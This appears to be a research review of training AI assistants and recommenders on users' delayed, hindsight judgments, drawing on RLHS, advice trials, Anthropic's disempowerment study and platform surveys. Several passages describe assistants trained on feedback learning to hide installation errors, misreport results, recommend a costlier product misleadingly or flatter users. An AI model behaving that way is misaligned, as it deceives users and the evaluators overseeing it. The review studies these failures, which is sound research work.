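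Liang and colleagues found a similar failure in one of their hindsight-trained models. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant said only A was suitable. The customer bought A, and its racks did adjust, so nothing in the outcome showed that the advice was wrong. By the paper's measure, the purchase scored 770/950, or about 0.81. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to partial hindsight. A rater with oracle hindsight, who sees the full information about every option, would have noticed that B was cheaper and also suitable. But outside an experiment, people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

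A year before RLHS, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI system does. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the user judges it by a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. A log with no message could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried the installation. If the user thinks the assistant is unlikely to hide failures, training will favour hiding them.

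Their central result has a short proof. Let $J$ be how good a way of behaving really is on average, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ how good it looks to the evaluator. The two differ by the evaluator's average overestimate $E^+$ and average underestimate $E^-$:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Training on the evaluator's feedback selects the behaviour that looks best to them. If it looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worse, then its observed value $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its true value $J$ is lower, so overestimation minus underestimation, $E^+ - E^-$, must be higher. This means the evaluator overestimates more or underestimates less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value in order to look good. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked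 and leaves no time to plan what to do next. This theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

The dishwasher is a case of deceptive inflation. The customer believes they got the cheapest suitable model, which would score 1, but the purchase scored 0.81.

Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from the one Lang and colleagues studied, in which evaluators can't see what has happened. RLHS is meant for people who can't predict what will happen. The shopping experiments blur this distinction, because a television's resolution is already fixed during the conversation and the customer just can't see it. "Hindsight" here means being told the resolution later. A developer with the same product details could skip the simulation and check the assistant's claims against them. The method would be more valuable where no such record exists, as with a choice of career,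 but there the world model would have to actually forecast the outcome.

Working out what the evaluator could see may help correct the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Training that took those beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three cases out of four, though they attributed one of the three to luck. Even when the evaluator's beliefs are known, feedback may not be enough to determine what the evaluator prefers. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of ratings can show how much the user minds having them switched off.

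Real people's beliefs are also unknown. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of interpreting a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. It describes an experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball, although the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet model such beliefs precisely.

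Lang and colleagues also mention a harder case, which they don't analyze, where the AI system itself reports the results of its actions. In their example, a system manages someone's savings and falsely says they are growing. Simulated hindsight comes close to this case whenever the assistant's own model generates the outcomes, which is why it is so important to keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

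### Do simulated customers behave like real ones?

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios. Thirty participants judged each scenario, and the model picked the same shop as the majority every time. It also matched people's decisions about what to buy 95% of the time.

This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would match it on all ten about 6% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also hides disagreement among the participants. If 70% of people prefer one shop, a model that picks it agrees with the majority but is wrong about the other 30%.

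Other studies comparing models with individuals have found lower agreement. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini simulated the buyers from an earlier experiment and matched the real participants' answers 61.6% of the time. It did better than chance for about four in five participants, but the paper concludes that it is not accurate enough to replace human evaluation reliably. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a simulated user of coding assistants against records from five AI researchers. The simulated user identified the preference behind about two-thirds of the researchers' 357 corrections to the assistant.

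More information about a person can help a model predict their judgments. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave models examples of one evaluator's past judgments and asked them to predict that evaluator's other judgments. The examples improved predictions about helpfulness in 50 of 64 set-ups, and about harmlessness in 43. Liang and colleagues suggest personalised hindsight simulation as future work. But *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user can look reasonable and still leave out what drives their behaviour. Its method runs a conversation with the simulated user, compares it with what the real user did, and revises the description.

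The simulated customer in the shopping experiments had a relatively easy judgment to make. The prompt stated the requirement outright, and the rating instructions listed "misleading or incorrect information" under the lowest satisfaction score and accurate information under the highest. Once the model learned that the television lacked 8K, a low rating more or less followed from the instructions. A real customer might blame himself for not checking, or decide that he doesn't mind. He might also blame the assistant for bad luck or praise it for good luck, and a system that learns only from results can't easily correct for this. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), which is about AI agents that learn from their own results, notes that such training reinforces a lucky success exactly as much as a confident one.

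El and Zou (2025) write in *Moloch's Bargain* that a growing body of work suggests that optimising language models with simulated users "holds substantial promise". RLHS supports that view for facts like screen resolution. The result is harder to extend to the models people use now, because RLHS was tested on Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and Llama-3-8B, from 2024. A stronger assistant might answer honestly about resolution without special training, or it might find subtler ways to please customers that revealing one fact wouldn't expose.

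Advice with slower consequences would also need much longer simulations. The proof in the RLHS paper supports showing the rater as much of the aftermath as possible. But *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites a benchmark on which both reward models and language models acting as judges became much less accurate as the sequences they judged grew longer. Simulating a year after a job change, rather than a week, might therefore capture more of what matters but still produce a worse label.

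A better test would compare simulated reactions with those of real users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) does this for 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. But those users reacted during the conversation, mostly before they could have acted on the advice. Even a simulator that reproduced their reactions perfectly might be wrong about how they felt later, after following advice to quit a job or send a letter.

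## What do chatbot users report after acting on its advice?

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that most people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. But on average, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies. In *Who's in Charge?*, some users of Claude wrote that they regretted sending messages it had drafted, while most of those who had acted on false beliefs still believed them. These reports concern real decisions, unlike the pretend purchases that Liang and colleagues used to test simulated hindsight.

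### Regret that users write into the chat

The Claude study covers about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could give someone false beliefs (reality distortion), give them value judgments that aren't really their own (value judgment distortion), or lead them to act against their values (action distortion).

A small model first filtered out conversations where none of this was likely, such as most requests for coding help. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test on 350 ratings, it matched a human's label 74% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time.

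These ratings measure the potential for distortion. If a chatbot writes every word of a text to someone's ex-partner, the conversation has potential for action distortion, even if the user would have said much the same thing unaided. Opus also searched users' messages for signs that distortion had happened, which the paper calls "actualized" distortion. The counts in the third column are calculated from the percentages.

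| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened | What users mostly wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 7,200 conversations | 0.048%, or about 720 | They still believed it |
| Value judgments | 7,883 conversations | None found | |
| Actions | 13,172 conversations | 0.018%, or about 270 | They regretted it |

The regretted messages had mostly gone to romantic interests, relatives and ex-partners. Users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though these phrases may not be exact because a model summarised the conversations to protect privacy. Users' false beliefs included that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of such beliefs.

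Opus looked for different signs of harm in actions and beliefs, so we can't safely conclude that people regret bad messages but not bad beliefs. The main signs for actions were regret and resentment, while those for beliefs included acting on something false. A user who sent a message that misrepresented them, and never minded, would probably not have been counted. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of the people who send AI-drafted messages regret it.

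The false beliefs are still a serious problem for hindsight labels, because people can't regret acting on a false belief until they discover it was false. The customer with the television finds out when he plays an 8K film, but someone who has accused their colleagues of spying may take the colleagues' coldness afterwards as further proof. That user would report being satisfied in a survey a month later, and might still do so a year later.

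The researchers could also see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They would miss someone who sent a message on Tuesday, regretted it on Thursday, and then told a friend, started a new chat or never used Claude again. They say their figures are therefore probably a lower bound. The method is also more likely to catch regret that comes quickly, because a user who gets an angry reply within minutes may well still have the chat open, but one whose friendship slowly cools probably won't go back to it.

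The same limit applies to value judgments, where the researchers found no cases. They compare this kind of distortion to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later, which a single conversation would be unlikely to show.

Voiced regret is a very sparse source of training labels. Opus flagged signs of actualised action distortion in about one conversation in 5,600, and the users in those conversations are unusual in that they came back to tell the chatbot about it.

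### Thumbs-up ratings before and after the consequences

The researchers also analysed 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and for those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But it was well below average where there were signs that action or value judgment distortion had occurred.

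Approval seems to be high at first and low once people have seen the consequences. That pattern would justify hindsight labels, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

The result for value judgments is the least reliable, mainly because the researchers looked for real examples on which to check this classifier and found none. They therefore had no evidence that it could recognise a true case, and the low approval reported for this category deserves little weight. The December analysis found no actualised cases, but this doesn't contradict the result because the two analyses used different conversations. The rated ones cover more than a year, and people may be more likely to rate a chat that went unusually well or badly.

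The low approval for actions is easier to believe, but it partly follows from the method. The classifier was given only what came before the rated message, so users will usually have expressed regret before they gave the rating. A user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is likely to press thumbs-down. Such a rating is already a hindsight label, because the user gave it after seeing what happened. A developer could try to pick out the ratings that users gave after acting on earlier advice.

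Timing could also explain the high approval of conversations with potential for distortion. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Conversations with this potential also became more common, especially after May 2025, so more of them came from months when approval was higher overall. From June 2025 onwards the average rate was about 83%, so timing alone could put these conversations roughly three points above the rate for the whole period. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, but it would take a comparison within each month to rule out timing. Anthropic also cautions that people who give ratings may not be typical users.

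These ratings also don't show whether users would have preferred a different answer, because each person rated only the conversation they had. To study the choice between answers, the researchers tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

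In one of these conversations, a tired user who has a deadline and hasn't had lunch asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer, which scored 0.838, orders the user to eat, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. The other, which scored −0.139, gives nearly the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The first answer is labeled disempowering, but plenty of people in that state would be glad the next day that someone had told them to eat. The label is therefore a poor guide to what people will regret.

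In Anthropic's data, users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with potential for reality distortion, where the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed. This makes it more plausible that thumbs ratings contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, although Anthropic's users were rating a different product.

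### What a control group adds

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked all their participants what had happened instead of waiting for people to come back. They recruited 2,302 people chosen to be representative of the UK. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned most participants to a 20-minute conversation about their topic with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, and the rest to a conversation about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about their well-being before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% took part in the follow-up, so dropout is a minor concern.

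At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. The figure was still above 60% for advice that an automated grader judged to be high-stakes.

If the researchers had studied only these people, they could easily have concluded that the advice worked. Those who followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and their well-being improved more.

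The hobby group shows why this would have been a mistake. In that group, 59.5% said they had followed advice the chatbot gave about hobbies. They rated the advice 0.98 points higher than non-followers did, compared with a gap of 1.00 in the advice group. Their well-being had also improved more than non-followers' had, by a margin at least as large as in the advice group.

This is easier to see with some notation. Let $Y_1$ be how a person would feel at the follow-up after getting personal advice, and $Y_0$ how the same person would feel after talking about hobbies. The benefit of the advice is $Y_1 - Y_0$, but nobody has both conversations. A satisfaction survey of advised users measures only $Y_1$. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average beforehand, so

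$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{advice group}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{hobby group}].$$

Comparing followers with non-followers doesn't work in the same way, because people choose whether to follow advice. Someone determined to change their life may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better in three weeks, with or without a chatbot.

A control group also guards against blaming the chatbot unfairly. Around 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression and anxiety, but the rates were about the same in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies, so there is no sign that the advice caused the decline. Some of the participants who got worse might still have sincerely said that they regretted the conversation.

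Just after the conversation, the advice group felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined well-being score. By the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better, so even a modest benefit is unlikely. The results also show that advice can look worse right after a chat than it does later. People may feel worse just after talking about a difficult problem, so training on mood at the end of a chat could teach a chatbot to change the subject.

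The trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because every participant talked to one. Both kinds of conversation may have helped, or neither may have. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped they had. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial provides little evidence about bad advice. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

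General well-being is also an imprecise measure of whether advice was good. Advice that helps someone negotiate a small pay rise may barely affect their answers about anxiety and mood three weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues also asked more directly whether the advice had made people feel better, and again found no difference between the groups. But the groups were judging advice about different topics, and people may expect less from a gardening tip than from advice about their marriage.

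### When people keep using the chatbot

Advice might work better if the chatbot knows more about the person asking. When GPT-4o had participants' personal details, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The participants whose details it had also had slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those who got advice without them, but no better than the hobby group.

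*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalisation, analysed data from 992 people who had discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in, and the third had no personal information.

After the last session, the researchers asked whether people regretted sharing information or regretted their decisions during the study. Neither kind of personalisation made a clear difference. According to a figure caption, the survey-based version may increase regret about sharing information, but the difference was 0.14 points with a standard error of 0.09, which chance could easily produce. The questions also came too early to test the advice well, because people might have acted on the first day's advice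 but had not had time to act on the last day's.

The daily ratings raise a different problem for hindsight labels. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and rated it as more useful and more competent, by about 0.14 points a session on each measure. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were stayed flat, so some of the rise in perceived usefulness may reflect familiarity rather than better answers. A developer who compared first-day ratings with fifth-day ratings could mistake that rise for evidence that the advice had worked out well. Comparing people who have used the chatbot for the same length of time would avoid the problem.

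Five days of advice also seem to have made some people less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. This change occurred among those who used the version without personal information or the one that remembered earlier sessions. If they then ask others less often, they will get fewer second opinions, which are one of the ways people find out that advice was bad.

### Sycophantic advice about other people

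Flattery may make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between following advice and their overall measure of sycophancy. When they broke this measure down, they found that people whose conversations contained more flattery were more likely to have followed the advice. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it can't show that flattery was the cause.

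Experiments can come closer to showing what sycophancy does. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to act considerately towards others. *Who's in Charge?* also describes this research and reports that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair real conflicts in their lives.

These results are about intentions, but they suggest another way hindsight labels can go wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that they were right to stop speaking to their sister. If the user never calls her, they won't find out that she would have apologised, and they may stay grateful for the advice. Similarly, the shopper who bought the more expensive dishwasher never learned that a cheaper one would have been good enough. The advice has also hurt the sister, but the label doesn't reflect this because only the user rates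 the conversation.

### Using later reports in training

*Who's in Charge?* recommends research on training that accounts for users' long-term outcomes, and suggests that assistants could occasionally check in with users. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests how a developer might make those check-ins more informative. The developer could randomly assign users to one of two versions of an assistant, ask everyone the same question a few weeks later, and compare the average answers. Mood changes that would have happened anyway and differences in motivation would then affect both groups about equally.

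This would need a lot of people if the difference between the versions was small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 in each group, and a difference of 0.05 requires about 6,300. Even then, the developer would learn only which version did better overall. A reward model has to score individual answers, which would take either far more data or assumptions about which answers made the difference.

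Random assignment also can't correct mistaken reports. If one version of the chatbot was better at falsely convincing people that their colleagues were spying on them, and those people stayed grateful for the warning, that version could still get better reports.

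## What have recommender systems learned by asking users afterwards?

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees next, learn mostly from what people click and how long they watch. Many platforms now also ask people what they thought of an item, and Meta reports that using the answers improved its video recommendations. But platforms usually ask within seconds, so the answers are closer to immediate approval than to hindsight. The best evidence for waiting comes from experiments in which a change to the ranking affected people's activity one way at first and the opposite way months or years later.

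### Why a long session can be a bad sign

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person scrolling through a feed as two selves: an impulsive self that reacts to the current item and a reflective self that cares about the whole visit. The paper compares this person to a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips while hoping the host will move the bowl, though a host who judges only by what guests eat will refill it.

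The model needs four numbers:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time an item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to see the next one, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

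The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the person gains $v - W$ from each. After that, they can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs them $W$. The expected length of a session $T$ and its net benefit $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

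If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$. The table compares a feed where moreish items are worth no more than others ($v = 1.5$) with one where they are worth more ($v = 1.5 + 0.4p$). The numbers are made up.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit if moreish items are no better | Net benefit if moreish items are also better |
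|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (stays away) | 0 (stays away) |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell these feeds apart. Raising moreishness from 0 to 0.5 makes people worse off on one feed and better off on the other, but sessions grow from 10 items to 11 on both. If the platform keeps pushing for longer sessions, people on either feed eventually gain almost nothing and then abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both kinds of case, the level of moreishness that makes sessions longest leaves people with a net benefit of exactly zero.

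This happens even if the platform wants only to benefit its users, because it can observe $T$ but not $S$. Asking people is an obvious way to learn about $S$. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which assumes an answer to the question of authority.

### Why ratings might be better than clicks

Asking helps only if impulse affects people's answers less than it affects their clicks. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, make this an explicit assumption. In their model, each item has an enrichment $u$, which is what the person really gets from it, and a temptation $t$, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the item with the highest value of

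$$\lambda_C\,u + (1-\lambda_C)\,t,$$

and after consuming it they give a rating based on

$$\lambda_F\,u + (1-\lambda_F)\,t, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_F > \lambda_C.$$

In their simulations, the typical weight on enrichment is about 0.25 when people choose and 0.75 when they rate, with the rest on temptation. Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a celebrity clip has 3 and 9. A user would choose the clip, by 7.5 to 3.5, but would rate the documentary higher, by 6.5 to 4.5. Because the weights differ, a platform that has both choices and ratings can try to estimate enrichment and temptation separately.

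People may not watch the film they would rate highest, so a recommender needs to consider more than ratings. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their method therefore accounts for what the person might do instead of watching. It can also recommend something dull to a student who ought to be revising, so that the student goes back to work.

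The method gave simulated users more enrichment than recommending by clicks or by ratings did. But these users were simulated to behave as the model assumes, even in a test that started from real film ratings, so the result doesn't show that real people's ratings depend less on temptation than their choices do. Anwar and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible for someone writing a film review, but less so for someone answering a pop-up between two videos.

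### What people regret at the end of the day

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave people more time to reflect. For a week, 17 Android users in the United States ran an app that sampled their phone use, asked why they had opened each app and took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 pm each day, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated how much they agreed that they regretted each session, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers waited until the evening partly because judging regret may take some thought.

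They then had GPT-4o sort 34,313 screenshots from 664 sessions on Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit by what the person was doing. Its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time. Participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on algorithmically recommended content or on comments. Sessions spent on posts from accounts they followed came next, and they regretted messaging and searching least.

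Regret also depended on why people had picked up the phone. Across all kinds of apps, they most regretted sessions that they had begun with no specific goal. On social media, drifting away from a goal mattered less than one might expect:

| Reason for opening the app | What happened | Average regret (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| To communicate | Only communicated | 2.87 |
| To communicate | Did other things too | 3.02 |
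| To browse social media | Any activity | 3.95 |

These results are good evidence that people distinguish between kinds of social media use in hindsight, but weaker evidence that recommended videos cause regret. People avoiding work may be more likely to scroll through recommendations, and may later regret avoiding the work. One participant said that looking at Facebook as a deliberate break was less regrettable than doing it to procrastinate. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, $W$ was higher when there was work to do, so the same posts left the person worse off.

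Guo and colleagues found that recommended content and comments still predicted regret after they controlled for session length and the person's reason for opening the app. But they didn't separately measure what else people should have been doing. The sample is also small, and some people may have reported regret because they felt they ought to regret using social media.

A session rating is also hard to train on. If someone watches 40 videos and regrets the evening, the rating doesn't show whether one of the videos was bad or whether all of them were fine and 40 was too many. If a recommender marked down every video in the session, its scores would partly reflect whether the person had a deadline or stayed up too late.

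### How a survey answer changes a feed

Platforms avoid this problem by asking about single videos. They can't ask about every view, so they ask about a sample and predict the answers for the rest. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, describes how a large social media platform does this.

1. The platform randomly picks some recommended videos, including ones people skip. Immediately after each, it asks how likely the person is to return "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries.
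2. They reweight the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.
3. They train a model to predict, for any person and any video, the probability $\hat p$ that the answer would be "likely" or "very likely". The model uses information the platform already has, such as the person's past behaviour and the video's topic.
4. The platform adds the prediction to the score that determines which videos people see:

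$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38 \le \hat p \le 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38. \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the adjustments. Videos in the middle range keep their old scores because the model's predictions for them are too uncertain.

In a 14-day experiment, this raised the number of sessions per user by 0.03%, or about one extra session for every 3,300, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. People also reported content 1.36% less often and pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. (The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for a count of sessions.) So the clearest benefit was that people saw fewer videos they disliked.

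In January 2026, Meta described a similar system for Facebook Reels, its short-video service. The User True Interest Survey asks people how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rule of thumb identified as good matches were good matches according to people's answers. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

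The rise in engagement alone doesn't show whether the videos were better or harder to stop watching. The ratings suggest they were better, at least in people's immediate opinion. But Meta trained the system on answers to the same question, so the higher ratings mainly show that the training achieved its aim.

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a question on about 0.5% of views and gets a response less than 2% of the time, which amounts to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Clicks and viewing times would normally outweigh so few answers, so Li and colleagues give the answers a separate small set of parameters within the ranking model.

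Companies were using this approach well before these papers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about single items. YouTube had publicly described training a model to predict survey answers for all its users. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically correlated with people's real answers at about 0.2. At that level, a video predicted to be rated one standard deviation above average will, on average, be rated only 0.2 standard deviations above it.

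An experiment on Twitter used people's own answers, so it didn't have to predict them. Researchers asked people whether they wanted to see each of about 20 tweets, then built a new timeline from the ten they most wanted to see. One version broke ties by ranking tweets hostile to a political out-group lower. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that this version had less angry, partisan and hostile content than Twitter's own ranking, a chronological timeline or a ranking by stated preference alone. It satisfied people's stated preferences as well as the ranking without the tie-break did, because the tie-break never put an unwanted tweet above a wanted one. The new timelines matched people's answers by design, so the experiment can't show whether people would still have preferred them a month later.

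### Questions that come too soon

Kuaishou's question can appear once someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, while it is still playing. Meta's questions come right after the video. These questions can help show whether someone likes what they are watching, but the person has learned almost nothing new about its consequences by the time they answer. Someone could honestly say that every video matched their interests and later regret staying up to watch them.

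*Retentive Relevance* had people forecast what they would do, and their forecasts were fairly good. Adding these answers to the platform's existing data raised the accuracy of predicting who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" instead left the accuracy at 78%.

Asking whether videos are worth people's time is closer to what a hindsight label is meant to measure, even if a company that wants people to return might see reason to stop asking. Return visits may depend on other things. The question may also have been too easy to answer favourably. Participants in the 2024 workshop said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on five-point scales, and that being worth someone's time is a low bar.

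The question about interests also hardly improved predictions of next-day return, with an accuracy of 78.2%. Yet Meta says that retention improved when it used the same question to rank Reels, although it gives no figure. Predicting one person's return from one answer is therefore a poor test of how useful the question will be in ranking, because a single video may have little effect on whether someone returns the next day, while the effects of better choices accumulate over hundreds of videos.

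Picking questions by what their answers predict carries another risk. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way are no longer independent evidence of what users want, though they may be a reasonable way to find misinformation.

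### Is coming back a good sign?

Some systems use retention, meaning whether users return, as the label. This makes sense in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the reflective self decides whether to open the app, though impulse can prolong the visit. Anwar and colleagues cite *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper by Agarwal and others that uses the chance that a user will return as a proxy for long-term satisfaction.

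But in the model, people return whenever they expect any net benefit. Someone who gains 1 from each visit comes back just as someone who gains 5 does, so we can't use retention to tell a barely worthwhile feed from a very good one. Real people also don't always weigh the benefits before returning. One of Guo and colleagues' participants described opening Instagram "as a habit for no reason". If people can also open the app on impulse, coming back doesn't even show that they expect to benefit.

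Retention is also hard to connect to particular recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation. In its data, only about 4% of rarely active users became more active and stayed that way. Some kinds of shallow engagement seemed to predict this change, but the relationship reversed once the researchers adjusted for how many items people had been shown, while saving an item remained a good sign.

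Training a recommender on return visits can increase them. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, tested this for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks counted as revisits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. The share of users with a session of at least five minutes did not measurably change. Neither result shows whether users were glad they came back.

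### Effects that reverse over time

Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments that show why the length of a test matters. For one random group of users, Facebook removed some of the ranking scores that pushed down low-quality content, such as clickbait. YouTube did roughly the opposite by pushing down videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
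|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality scores | Items viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity down after two years |
| YouTube pushes down tabloid-style videos | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time up after three months |

Both companies would have drawn the wrong conclusion about long-term activity from the early results. YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it began to rank by viewing time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Meta's 14-day test of *Retentive Relevance* was too short to detect reversals like these, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value to users.

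The reversals fit the idea that low-quality content can hold people's attention for a while before they tire of it. But the public evidence is second-hand, from leaked documents and books, and doesn't include the size of the later effects. Facebook may also have changed its quality scores during the two years, so the early and later results may reflect different sets of changes. People who use a platform less after two years may have become dissatisfied with it, but the outcome measured in each case was activity, not users' own reports of satisfaction.

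### Asking about more than one video

Some platforms ask people at the start of a visit what they thought of their previous one. The answers are closer to hindsight labels because people have had time to notice that they slept badly or missed a deadline. However, people who have quit the platform never see the question.

Surveys that ask broader questions rarely detect an effect from a change in ranking. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, a survey that large would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just 0.02 standard deviations. An internal Facebook document described the company's measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product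 decisions".

Questions about specific experiences work better than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change. One platform at the 2024 workshop recommended surveys about a whole session as a compromise between asking about one item and asking about someone's life.

There is little public research on recommenders that survey the same people repeatedly over a long period. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published work on how people's experience of these systems changes over time, or on how long a change in recommendations takes to have an effect. The paper describes POPROX, a news recommender that researchers can use to run experiments with regular readers. POPROX surveys these readers in a repeating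 cycle, using one question for each thing it measures, and its researchers are considering whether they will have to pay people to answer.

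## How accurately do people remember what they are asked to rate?

People rate an experience roughly according to how they felt during it, but they take little account of how long it lasted and sometimes give extra weight to its most intense and final moments. They also tend to remember the option they chose more favourably. A survey that waits for consequences to appear has to rely on these memories.

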